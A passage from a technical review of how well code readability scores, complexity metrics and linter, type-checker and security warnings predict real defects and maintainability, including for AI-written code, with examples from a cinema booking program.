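Posnett and colleagues then got slightly better results on the same ratings, with an accuracy of 83 per cent, using three features. Two of these, lines of code and Halstead volume, measure size, and the third, token entropy, reflects how varied the tokens are. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, found that people tended to rate code with more statements and declarations as less readable in all six data sets they examined. The correlation was −0.14 for Buse and Weimer's snippets but −0.57 for the 304 Java files with expert ratings, probably because whole files differ far more in length. A readability model can therefore look independent of size on short snippets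 but behave much like a line count on whole files. This fits the finding by Chowdhury and colleagues that nearly all long methods have similarly low readability scores.

Scalabrino and colleagues added features based on the words in the code, such as how specific the names are and whether the comments match the code. They trained their 104-feature model on the two main earlier sets of ratings plus 200 Java methods rated by nine students, and it reached 85 per cent accuracy.

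A metric that predicts readability ratings does not necessarily predict understanding. Scalabrino's readability score was one of the 121 metrics that failed to capture comprehension. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) identifies textual coherence, the overlap in vocabulary between blocks of code, as one of the score's most important textual features. In the comprehension study, however, readers of more coherent methods gave slightly fewer correct answers.

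### The test on AI-generated Java

In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether readability models could guide the training of language models. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo solve programming puzzles in Java and kept 120 working solutions of at most 50 lines. Then 390 programmers judged whether the snippets were readable, each rating about seven.

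A majority of programmers found 93 snippets readable and 16 unreadable, and the researchers dropped 11 with no clear majority. Calling every remaining snippet readable would be right 85 per cent of the time. The researchers compared each model's labels with the majority's using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. Wang and Barr later used rank correlation to compare the models' scores for 119 of the snippets with the share of programmers who found each one readable. They had to rebuild two of the models, Dorn's and Mi's.

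| Model | Features | MCC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalabrino | 104 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Posnett | 3 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Dorn | 7 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Mi (a neural network) | Learned from the code | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| Statement count | 1 | Not tested | −0.28 |

Posnett's model did badly on the first test because its cutoff labeled 118 of the 120 snippets readable. The order of its scores was still somewhat informative, so it did fairly well on the second test. Scalabrino's model did best on both tests, but even with 104 features it ranked the snippets only slightly better than simply preferring shorter code would have. With 119 snippets, that difference could easily be due to chance.

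The programmers agreed little with one another, at 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. This doesn't explain the models' errors, because each snippet had about 23 ratings, and an average over that many people is far steadier than one person's opinion. But because individual ratings varied so much, even a perfect model of the average would often be wrong about an individual programmer.

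A developer who wants to choose between two versions of a program needs a score that falls when the code gets worse. Wang and Barr tested this by taking classes from well-kept projects and making 13 kinds of harmful change, such as deleting comments, adding dead code or replacing names with meaningless ones. Scalabrino's score fell for 61 per cent of the altered Java classes and Posnett's for 34 per cent. When only the names changed, Scalabrino's score fell just 24 per cent of the time. In a 2019 study cited by *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness* (2025), the models also failed to capture readability improvements that developers had documented on GitHub.

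Wang and Barr's own model did much better, giving lower scores to 94 per cent of the altered Java classes and 88 per cent of the Python ones. It combines simple counts with features from small language models, such as how predictable each name is from the code before it. After training on the other five data sets, its rank correlation with ratings of the AI-generated Java was 0.54, although they had used all six data sets to choose its features. They compared the model only with ratings, not with reading times or correct answers.

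### Which claims the scores can support

A higher Cognitive Complexity score is evidence that an average reader will probably need longer to understand one function than another, provided the two are about the same length or a line count would not make the same prediction. It is not evidence that readers will make more mistakes. A learned readability score is evidence of what people will think of the code, but for AI-generated Java the older models predict even that only weakly.

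None of these metrics shows whether a particular developer will understand a particular function. Measuring that requires watching the developer read. *NRevisit* (2025) counted how often programmers' eyes returned to each region of the code, and the counts correlated with mental effort, measured with scalp electrodes, at 0.91 to 0.99. An eye tracker can help a team study its own reviewers, but a person has to read every program on screen.

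## Linter, type-checker and security warnings

A readability score rates a snippet as a whole, but it doesn't tell a programmer which line to fix. An analyzer warning points to a line and names the rule that the line breaks. This Python function, which lists the seats booked under a name, breaks rules of four kinds:

```python
def seats_for(db, Name: str, found=[]):
    for row in db.execute(f"SELECT seat FROM bookings WHERE name = '{Name}'"):
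        found.append(row[0])
    return "Seats booked: " + len(found)
```

| Warning | What the tool establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Style: `Name` has a capital letter | The code breaks a naming rule | Whether this confuses anyone |
| Probable bug: `found=[]` as a default | The code matches a pattern that often causes bugs | Whether the programmer meant it |
| Type error: text plus a number | The two types do not fit together | Whether the program ever runs the line |
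| Security flaw: a name pasted into a database query | The query contains text from a variable | Whether an attacker can choose the text |

Python creates the default list only once, so every call adds to the seats found by earlier calls. Some programmers do this deliberately to store results, but here the second customer would see the first customer's seats. The last line crashes whenever it runs, because Python can't add a number to text. Anyone who enters the name `x' OR '1'='1` makes the query return every booking in the cinema.

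A combined count falls by one whether the coder renames `Name` or fixes the crash. Weighting the warnings helps only if the weights reflect how much harm each problem does. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) scored Python programs by giving security warnings 10 to 30 penalty points and every Pylint message 3, whether it reported an error or a missing description. They call these weights preliminary. They also check first that a program passes its tests, which should catch many of the errors. Without the tests, a program that uses an undefined variable would score the same as one with a badly named variable.

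### How often a warning is right

Precision is the share of a tool's warnings that are correct. *A critical comparison on six static analysis tools* (Lenarduzzi, Pecorelli and colleagues, 2022) ran the six tools on 47 Java projects and had two experienced inspectors check a sample of 367 to 384 warnings from each tool.

| Tool | Warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Checkstyle | 9,686,813 | 86% |
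| PMD | 3,380,493 | 52% |
| SonarQube | 418,433 | 18% |
| FindBugs | 33,704 | 57% |
| Better Code Hub | 27,888 | 29% |
| Coverity Scan | 7,431 | 37% |

In this study, the inspectors counted a warning as correct if they judged it a real quality issue, even if it was not a bug. Checkstyle has the highest precision because its rules are simple, such as checking whether a line is indented according to the standard. Warnings about indentation and tab characters make up 47 per cent of all warnings from the six tools, so a total across tools would largely measure the layout of the code.

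SonarQube's 18 per cent covers warnings about style as well as bugs, so it is also not the probability that a flagged line contains a bug. Its most common warning in these projects was that the parts of a class were in the wrong order. The low figure is still a problem for anyone who measures quality by SonarQube's issue count, because the inspectors rejected about four in five of the issues they sampled. The researchers consider their figures a lower bound because they ran every tool with its default settings and did not systematically check each project's own conventions. For example, PMD expects the name of every abstract class to contain "Abstract", which some projects had deliberately decided against.

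The tools also rarely flagged the same code. FindBugs and PMD overlapped the most, but PMD flagged the same location for only 9.4 per cent of FindBugs's warnings. Lenarduzzi and colleagues examined 66 matches between rules that always occurred together and found that only six concerned the same problem. A program that gets no warnings from one tool may therefore get many from another.

### How many known bugs the tools catch

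A tool can have high precision but low recall, which is the share of real bugs it finds. *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (Habib and Pradel, 2018) measured recall on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. Habib and Pradel ran the bug finders SpotBugs (the successor to FindBugs), Infer and Error Prone, then checked by hand whether each promising warning really pointed to the bug. *Are automated static analysis tools worth it?* (Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski, 2021) reports that the three tools together found 27 of the 594 bugs, or 4.5 per cent. The tools mostly found different bugs, so running all three found more than running any one.

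Many bugs break no general rule. If `ticket_price` gave students 15 per cent off instead of 20, only someone who knew the cinema's prices could tell that the code was wrong.

Lowering the confidence threshold for warnings raises recall but produces a very large number of warnings. In *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019), SpotBugs was set to report even its least confident warnings. It produced more than 200 million warnings and flagged the faulty line for about 12 per cent of bugs that a one-statement change could fix. Some of these matches may be coincidental, because the study counted any warning on the right line as a success.

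These studies probably understate how much bug finders help a team that uses them every day. A bug that a developer fixes because of a warning, before the change reaches the shared repository, never enters a collection of known bugs. Better rules could also help the tools find more bugs. *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2023) describes work by Mehrpour and LaToza, who rewrote problems found by human code reviewers as rules and estimated that static analysis might detect up to three quarters of defects. The estimate assumes that someone writes the rules, and it is based on problems that reviewers had already found.

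### Warnings and later faults

A warning could also be useful without pointing to a bug, if code with many warnings tends to develop faults later. SonarQube sorts its rules into bugs, code smells and vulnerabilities, and its "bug" rules are supposed to mark code that will soon fail. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults* (Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi, 2019) compared the faults per line in classes with and without SonarQube issues, using snapshots of 33 Apache projects taken every six months. The comparison covered about 200,000 classes.

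Cliff's delta measures this difference as the chance that a randomly chosen class with issues has more faults per line than a randomly chosen clean one, minus the chance of the reverse, so 0 means no difference. The delta was 0.005 for all issues and 0.004 for issues of the "bug" type. At most one of the 36 "bug" rules found in the projects was associated with more faults. One of the few rules with a clear association concerned the position of a closing curly bracket, which is probably a coincidence among 173 rules.

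The deltas are less conclusive than they look, because very few classes had any faults. If 5 per cent of classes with issues had a fault and 1 per cent of clean ones did, the risk would differ fivefold, but the delta would be about 0.04, which counts as negligible in the study. Three of the 33 projects also supplied 81 per cent of the faults. The study doesn't support SonarQube's "bug" label, but it can't rule out that some issues considerably increase a small risk of faults.

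Trautsch and colleagues used a more reliable record of 1,723 bugs in 23 Apache projects, in which at least three of four researchers had agreed on the lines that fixed each bug. They traced those lines back to the change that introduced the bug and counted PMD warnings per line of code.

When the researchers compared changes that introduced bugs with other changes, the files with new bugs had slightly more warnings per line. The effect size (delta) was 0.05 with all 314 PMD rules and 0.10 with the 49 rules that the Maven build tool enables by default. Even at 0.10, the file with the new bug would have more warnings per line in only about 55 of 100 such comparisons. Files with new bugs had fewer warnings per line than the rest of the project, because warnings per line tend to fall over a project's life and files that developers are working on tend to have fewer than old, untouched files.

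The stronger result for the 49 default rules suggests that the choice of rules matters more than the number of warnings. Earlier work described by Trautsch and colleagues also suggests this. Rahman and colleagues found in 2014 that FindBugs, which looks mainly for probable bugs, outperformed statistical defect prediction, while PMD, which has many style rules, did not. Nagappan and Ball found that static analysis warnings could predict which Microsoft modules had more defects for their size.

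Projects that use an analyzer may also have fewer defects for reasons unrelated to the analyzer. *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution* (2019) found a lower defect density in projects that ran the analyzer PMD as part of their build, but noted that developers who take care of their code may be more likely to install such a tool.

### Type errors and missing annotations

A type checker compares how a program uses each value with the type that the programmer declared or that the checker inferred. The declarations are called annotations. Here is `ticket_price` with annotations and two calls:

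```python
def ticket_price(base: float, customer: str) -> float:
    return base * (1 - DISCOUNT.get(customer, 0))

ticket_price("12", "student")   # type error, and it crashes
ticket_price(12, None)          # type error, but it returns 12
```

Both calls contradict the annotations. The call with `"12"` is a bug, because Python cannot multiply text by 0.8. The call with `None` works, since a customer without a category pays full price, so the programmer may only need to correct the annotation. A type conflict proves that the code and its annotations are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

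Without annotations, a checker would accept both calls. In a strict mode, it would instead report the missing annotations rather than a type conflict. A programmer can also annotate `base` as `Any`, which allows every type and removes the error about `"12"` without preventing the crash. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026), which tests tools that add annotations to Python code, therefore compares how often the tools write `Any` as well as how many alarms the checker reports.

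Gao, Bird and Barr, in *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), measured how many bugs type annotations could have caught. They sampled 400 fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects and, in the code just before each fix, added annotations by hand around the faulty lines. They ran two type checkers on the result, Facebook's Flow and Microsoft's TypeScript. Each reported an error for 60 of the 400 bugs (15 per cent), and together they caught 63. Of the bugs that both missed, 78 per cent were failures to implement what the program was supposed to do, such as applying the wrong student discount.

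The 15 per cent probably underestimates the share of all bugs that annotations prevent, because these bugs had already survived the developers' own testing and review. But the researchers had seen each fix, so they knew where to put the annotations and often what the types should be. A team would have to annotate the code without that help. The result also depends on the version of the checker. TypeScript 2.0 added a strict check for missing values and caught 22 bugs that version 1.8 could not.

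Results for Python are similar. *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used the type checker mypy to study defects from 210 projects. According to *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025), it also concluded that types could have caught at least 15 per cent of them. The 2025 paper describes another study in which three checkers detected 35 per cent of 40 Python bugs without added annotations, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent.

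Type checkers can also report many errors in working programs. A study described in *Python 3 Types in the Wild* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2022) ran mypy on 2,678 repositories and found only 15 per cent free of type errors. The Python checker PyInder reported tens of thousands of warnings but identified only 34 real type errors, according to *Reflective Unit Test Generation for Precise Type Error Detection* (2025). *PyTy* (2024), a study of repairing type errors, excluded import warnings because they often mean only that the checker can't find a library. It also excluded "fixes" in which developers had merely added a comment telling the checker to ignore the line.

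A developer who uses mypy's error count as a training reward or grade should count type conflicts separately from missing annotations and missing libraries, and check how much of the code uses `Any`.

### Security scanners

Bandit, a security scanner for Python, looks for risky patterns, including calls to functions and libraries on a fixed list. It would flag the query in `seats_for` regardless of where the name came from. CodeQL, a more elaborate scanner, can follow data through a program. Its rule for this flaw looks for a path from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to the query. It would report nothing for `seats_for` alone, because the function doesn't show where the name comes from. The two scanners can give very different rates of insecure code for the same programs, so a published rate means little unless the tool and its rules are specified.

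A program that passes static analysis may still be insecure. Blyth and colleagues cite work by Wadhwa and colleagues in which code that people had confirmed to be insecure often passed Bandit and CodeQL. They also cite a study by Reynolds and colleagues that found 27 recurring patterns of false alarms in three commercial analyzers.

Tests on artificial bugs make scanners look better than they are. *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023) describes an evaluation in which tools that did well on artificial bugs missed a high percentage of publicly recorded vulnerabilities from 27 projects. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (2022) gives a likely reason. An artificial bug is usually a change to a single instruction, for example so that it reads one position past the end of a list, which is relatively easy to spot, while a real vulnerability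 may depend on code in several files.

A change that removes a warning can leave the code insecure or break it. In an example from Blyth and colleagues, a function counted the rows of a database table and pasted the table's name into the query. After a Bandit warning, GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, the standard remedy, and the paper counts the problem as resolved. But SQLite, which the example uses, accepts placeholders only for values, not for table names, so the new query would always fail and the function would print an error and return nothing. A test that called the function would catch this, but a second Bandit scan would not.

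The review *Beyond Passing Tests* found the same gap on a larger scale. The techniques it compared for making AI-written code more secure reduced the number of scanner warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure. Attacking the running program gives more direct evidence of its security. In BaxBench, a benchmark covered by the review, attacks succeeded on about half of the web applications that had passed their functional tests.

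### Which warnings most directly imply a fault

The precision figures cannot be used to rank the four kinds of warning, because the studies covered different languages and defined a correct warning differently. It is better to rank them by how much else must be true for a warning to mean that the program is faulty.

Type conflicts are the strongest evidence of a bug, provided that the checker knows both types and can find the libraries. For example, the last line of `seats_for` will crash if it runs, whatever the programmer intended. Errors about undefined variables are similarly strong evidence. An error that depends on a doubtful annotation, like the one for `ticket_price(12, None)`, is weaker evidence.

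Probable bugs come next. They depend on the programmer's intention, and the inspectors rejected 43 per cent of the FindBugs warnings they checked.

Security warnings rank third because the flagged code is a security flaw only if an attacker can reach it. A warning that traces a path from a web form to a database query is much stronger evidence than one that matches code against a list of risky functions. The ranking is by how likely a fault is, not by how much harm it would do, so a team may still want to check security warnings first.

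Style warnings and missing annotations come last. Checkstyle's indentation warnings are usually correct, but in a language like Java, indentation doesn't affect how the program runs.

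## Whether the metrics keep their meaning for AI-written code

The usual limit of 10 on cyclomatic complexity, the Code Health threshold of 9, and nearly all the correlations between metrics and defects or maintenance time come from experience with human-written code. They apply to AI-written code only if a given score indicates the same quality whoever wrote the program. Suppose the cinema's programmers write short functions when they understand a problem well, while a language model writes them when it leaves something out. Short functions would then indicate good code only when the programmers wrote them.

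### Matched functions in three languages

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of human and AI code. It compares 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, from about 34,000 GitHub repositories, with three AI versions of each. DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model each wrote one version from the function's first line and its docstring (a short description of what it does). The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B for C.

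| Average per function | Python, human / AI | Java, human / AI | C, human / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12.8 / 6.6 | 14.1 / 7.8 | 26.4 / 11.4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4.0 / 2.5 | 3.7 / 2.2 | 6.0 / 3.3 |
| Halstead volume | 611 / 274 | 602 / 297 | 1,030 / 400 |
| Maintainability Index | 61 / 68 | 60 / 67 | 52 / 62 |

The AI functions had about half the lines and 55 to 61 per cent of the branching of the human-written ones, so they score better on the Maintainability Index in every language. Improta and colleagues warn against reading this as better engineering, because the index rises automatically as functions shrink. Under Microsoft's formula, about 70 per cent of the index gap in Python comes from the difference in line count and only about 2 per cent from the difference in branching.

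Dividing complexity by length reverses the ranking. In Python, the AI functions have about 0.38 units of complexity per line and the human ones 0.32, mainly because the AI functions are shorter, and short functions score higher on this measure.

Improta and colleagues suspect that the models often left out error handling, unusual cases and checks on the input. For the cinema, a human and an AI version of one function might look like this:

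```python
def reserve(booking, hall, notify=True):
    if hall.free_seats == 0:
        raise HallFull(hall)
    booking.seat = hall.next_free()
    if notify:
        booking.customer.send_seat(booking.seat)
```

```python
def reserve(booking, hall, notify=True):
    booking.seat = hall.next_free()
```

The second version has two lines instead of six and a complexity of 1 instead of 3, but it ignores `notify` and does not handle a full hall. Unused arguments were common in the real data. Pylint found about 27,000 in the human Python functions and 33,000, 112,000 and 213,000 in the functions written by the three models.

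Nobody ran the functions, however, so the study can't show how often a shorter version lacked something users needed. The docstrings for Python and Java averaged only about 25 tokens. Given just "reserve the next free seat", for example, a model would have to guess what the human version did when the hall was full. Some of the difference in length may come from these brief instructions rather than from any habit of the models.

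### What remains once size is held fixed

Improta and colleagues then checked whether the metrics predict analyzer warnings. They used Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C, without the rules on style and documentation, and the scanner Semgrep for security. For human-written Java, the rank correlations with the number of PMD warnings were:

| Metric | Correlation | Correlation with size held fixed |
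|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Halstead volume | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

Most of the correlation also disappeared for GPT-3.5's Java and for human-written Python and C. With size held fixed, no metric had a correlation stronger than 0.21, positive or negative, with the total number of security warnings in any author's code.

Even the remaining 0.13 for complexity may be partly circular, because high complexity itself triggers some of the warnings. PMD's two rules against high cyclomatic and cognitive complexity produced about 14 per cent of the warnings in human-written Java.

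The study's clearest example of a metric whose meaning depends on the code's author is the Maintainability Index for DeepSeek-Coder. Among its outputs of similar length, those with a higher index, which should mean more maintainable code, had more warnings about the design of functions and classes. The correlation was 0.49 in Python and 0.42 in Java. DeepSeek-Coder often added simple, unneeded class structure, which keeps complexity low but triggers warnings such as "too few public methods". A team that used the index to choose among these outputs would have tended to pick the ones with more design warnings, although the warnings are mild.

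The same thing happened with code predictability, a different kind of metric. Improta and colleagues replaced all names with placeholders, then trained simple statistical models to guess each token from the few before it. Human code was the hardest to predict in all three languages. Less predictable human code had slightly more warnings, with correlations of 0.05 or 0.06 after adjusting for size. In DeepSeek-Coder's Python, the correlation was −0.18 because its most predictable output was boilerplate that repeatedly set off the same few warnings.

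### One rule and almost half the warnings

The warning counts are an unreliable outcome measure. In the human-written Python, a single Pylint rule produced 202,259 of the 429,247 warnings, or 47 per cent. The rule flags code outside a class that uses a name starting with an underscore, a prefix that by convention marks names for internal use. Improta and colleagues note that open-source developers often do this on purpose. Pylint also checked each function on its own, so it may have treated a method that reads `self._seat` as code outside the class.

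GPT-3.5's Python has fewer warnings per line than the human-written Python only if that rule is counted. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the human functions have 12 warnings per 100 lines with the rule and 6 without it, while GPT-3.5's have 10 and 9.

Security warnings did not rise with complexity either. Semgrep flagged 3 per cent of the human Java functions but 6 to 20 per cent of the AI functions, even though the latter were shorter and had fewer branches. In C, the human functions had the most high-severity warnings, mainly about buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory. These are warnings, not observed failures, so the study compares static measurements only with other static measurements.

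### A newer model

Most of the models in the main comparison are old. To test newer ones, Improta and colleagues built CQBench from 27,346 of the same tasks. They kept a task only if at least two of the three models had produced three or more warnings on it and shared a type of warning. They then gave 600 of these tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026.

Claude's functions had 99 per cent as many lines as the human versions in Python, 95 per cent in Java and 79 per cent in C. They had almost the same number of defect warnings, 933 compared with 947 for the human functions. But 30 per cent of Claude's functions had at least one security warning, compared with 23 per cent of the human ones.

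So short functions are probably typical of certain models, not of AI in general. The 600 tasks are not a representative sample, though. An output with three or more warnings is likely to be long, so the selection may have favoured tasks on which the older models also wrote more code. A team that adjusts its thresholds to one model will probably still have to adjust them again for the next.

### Changing the requirements

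A new program has no history of repairs, but researchers can create one by changing its requirements. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) did this in *MaintainCoder* with more than 500 Python problems based on existing benchmarks. Each problem changes an earlier one by adding a feature, altering its inputs or outputs, switching to another data structure, or requiring better error handling. A model first wrote a program for the original problem. GPT-4o-mini then had five attempts to modify it to meet the new requirement, and tests checked the result. Because GPT-4o-mini made all the modifications in the main experiment, differences in the pass rate should come from the original programs.

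The Maintainability Index of these programs sometimes improved while their cyclomatic complexity worsened. Programs that GPT-4o-mini wrote on its own for programming-competition problems from CodeContests had an average index of 57.8 and an average complexity of 6.1. When the model worked within MapCoder, a system of cooperating AI agents, the index improved to 66.1 but complexity worsened to 7.3. Wang and colleagues write that correctness fell in such cases. On CodeContests it rose slightly, from 24.2 to 25.0 per cent, but it fell on the other two problem sets in the main results, from 35.5 to 30.5 per cent and from 23.4 to 15.6 per cent, while the index again improved.

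They conclude that static metrics fail to reflect maintainability. Their published figures give a more mixed picture. Ranking all 17 models and systems on each problem set gives these correlations with the pass rate after the change:

| Problem set | Cyclomatic complexity | Maintainability Index |
|---|---|---|
| APPS (mixed difficulty) | 0.26 | −0.32 |
| CodeContests | −0.76 | 0.60 |
| xCodeEval (competition problems) | −0.68 | 0.23 |

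If the metrics work, complexity should correlate negatively and the index positively. Both correlations have the expected sign on the two sets of competition problems, and the one for complexity is strong. Both have the wrong sign on APPS, but those figures could easily be due to chance, since there are only 17 entries and several share a model.

Skill at solving the original problems may explain part of the APPS result. DeepSeek-V3 solved 66 per cent of them and GPT-4o-mini 44 per cent. DeepSeek-V3's programs were more complex, but more of them already worked, so GPT-4o-mini less often had to repair them as well as extend them. The pass rate after a change therefore isolates maintainability only among programs that were correct before the change.

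The size of the change is an even less reliable outcome. Wang and colleagues' own system, MaintainCoder, plans a program's structure before writing it. On APPS, its programs needed changes equal to 29 per cent of their original lines, compared with 140 per cent for plain GPT-4o-mini. But the average change was 19 lines for MaintainCoder and 17 for GPT-4o-mini. The percentages differ mainly because MaintainCoder's programs were much longer, at roughly 65 lines against 12 when calculated from these averages.

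MaintainCoder's higher pass rate, 50.5 per cent against 35.5, does not have this problem. Its programs also had the better index and about half the complexity per function, so both metrics ranked the programs correctly in that comparison.

### Agents that extend their own code

Making one change to a program tests its maintainability only in the short term. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents build a program and then extend it several times, across 36 problems with 196 stages in total. An agent might first write a tool that searches Python files, then add other languages, and later add automatic fixes. At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but it has no memory of writing that code and cannot see the tests. Its position is much like that of a developer who takes over someone else's program.

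Orlanski and colleagues measured two ways in which code might get worse. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that is used only once. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. Each function gets a weight,

```
weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
```

and erosion is the weight of the functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total weight. For example, one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 16 has a weight of 160. Ten functions with 16 lines and a complexity of 4 have a weight of 16 each, or 160 together. A program made of these 11 functions has an erosion of 0.5.

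Across 15 models, erosion rose between the first and last stage in 77 per cent of the runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5 per cent. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. Agent code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python repositories.

The comparison with human-written code is rough. A small command-line program can easily have most of its logic in one function, while a mature repository has thousands of functions to spread it over. The amount of work in one stage of the benchmark also differs from the amount between two sampled versions of a repository.

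A more useful question is whether eroded code is harder to extend. Orlanski and colleagues correlated each metric with the pass rate at the next stage and with what the agent's work on that stage cost:

| Metric | Next pass rate | Next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
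| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion hardly predicted whether the next extension would work, and plain LOC did better on both outcomes. None of eight other versions of the erosion formula did better than −0.14 on the pass rate. LOC's advantage may be partly due to timing, because programs and their lists of requirements both grow at every stage. Later stages could be harder because there is more to get right, whatever the length of the code.

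Orlanski and colleagues also tried to improve the code directly, with a prompt that told the agent to avoid nesting, oversized functions and needless checks. For GPT-5.5, the strongest agent they tested, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. However, the number of stages at which the agent passed every test fell from 29 to 18 out of 196, and the cost per stage rose by 11 per cent. The agent should have passed more stages if low erosion made programs easier to extend. The prompt may have distracted it from the task, which could have hidden a benefit of the cleaner code, but any such benefit was too small to show within the three to eight stages of each problem.

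### Projects that adopted an AI editor

In real projects, people and AI tools work on the same code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that had started to use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The researchers identified these projects by a Cursor configuration file and compared them with 1,380 similar projects that had none. For each month after adoption, they used projects that had never adopted Cursor, or had not yet done so, to estimate what would have happened without it.

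In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. The number of SonarQube warnings rose by 30 per cent and total Cognitive Complexity by 42 per cent, and these increases lasted. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

Both measures that rose, warnings and complexity, are totals that grow with the amount of code. He et al. controlled for lines of code, and in further models also for the pace of development. The effect on warnings was then no longer significant, and the rise in complexity shrank to 9 per cent. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from writing more code faster, and only a small part from code that was more complex for its size.

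The 9 per cent figure is closer to a comparison of the code itself, but maintainers have to deal with the whole 42 per cent. Also, if Cursor caused the faster growth, holding the pace of growth fixed removes part of Cursor's effect from the estimate. Evanco raised the same objection to controlling for class size.

The study also gives some evidence that the metrics still predict later work in code that AI helped to write. When a project's warnings and complexity rose, developers tended to add fewer lines the following month. This may mean the code had become harder to work on, although the number of lines added is a poor measure of progress. Also, a configuration file shows only that somebody set up Cursor, not which parts of the code it wrote.

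### When an AI does the maintenance

Metrics such as Code Health, CodeScene's score based on code smells, are meant to capture what makes code hard for people. Deep nesting and long functions might not be hard for an AI maintainer. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having AI models refactor 5,000 Python programs, improving their structure without changing what they do. The programs were correct solutions to competition problems, and the half with a Code Health of at least 9 counted as healthy. Tests showed whether each program still worked after refactoring. Two of the paper's four authors work for CodeScene.

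| Model or agent | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 54% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 59% |
| GLM-4 | 40% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code | 4% | 5% |

The five smaller models at the top of the table were significantly less likely to break healthy programs than unhealthy ones, by 15 to 31 per cent. The difference was not significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Code, an agent that uses the same model. Claude Code also made more cautious changes, mostly renaming variables and tidying the layout, which gave it fewer chances to break anything.

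The results for the two Claude systems leave open whether Code Health still matters for stronger AI. Borg and colleagues gave them only 1,000 programs because of the cost, and Claude Code broke 45. Its risk of breaking a program was 27 per cent lower for healthy programs, similar to the reduction for the smaller models, but the confidence interval runs from 59 per cent lower to 31 per cent higher. Even if the reduction is real, it would prevent only about one or two broken programs in every hundred.

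Borg and colleagues also trained small decision trees on Code Health, LOC and perplexity (how uncertain a language model is about each next token in the code) to predict which refactorings by the smaller models would fail. Code Health was the most informative of the three for every model, but the trees did little better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.57.

The comparison with LOC was also uneven. Borg and colleagues used only programs of 60 to 120 lines, to limit the effect of size. This is a sensible way to test whether Code Health reflects more than length, and Code Health seems to, at least for the smaller models. But the narrow range gives LOC little variation to predict with, so the comparison can't show which metric would do better in a repository where files range from ten lines to several thousand. Code Health and LOC had the same AUC on the 304 Java files that experts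 had rated, which did vary widely in length.

Competition programs are also single files that nobody meant to maintain. In a repository, an agent has to find the right files and understand how they depend on each other, and a file-level score gives little information about either task. SlopCodeBench is closer to repository work and used newer agents, but it tested erosion and verbosity, not Code Health. An experiment to test whether Code Health predicts where current agents fail in large repositories would need real codebases, files of every length and enough failures to analyze.

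## Why a metric that predicts quality can fail as a target

If such an experiment showed that Code Health reliably predicts where agents fail in large repositories, a team could use the score to decide which files need a human reviewer. But training a model to write higher-scoring code might not help, because a change can raise the score without removing what makes the agents fail.

### Prediction and intervention

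The cinema's refund rules depend on the ticket, the customer and the method of payment, so a function that applies them needs many branches. It will probably also have more bugs than `ticket_price`, because the rules are easy to misunderstand. Complexity therefore predicts bugs. But if the misunderstandings cause the bugs, lowering the complexity number without clarifying the rules will not remove the bugs.

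Causal inference has a notation for this difference, in which E stands for an average:

```
prediction:     E[defects | complexity = 5]
intervention:   E[defects | do(complexity = 5)]
```

The first line is the average number of defects in functions that already have a complexity of 5. The second is the average after someone rewrites functions to have that complexity. The two averages can differ whenever something else, such as difficult rules or size, affects both complexity and defects.

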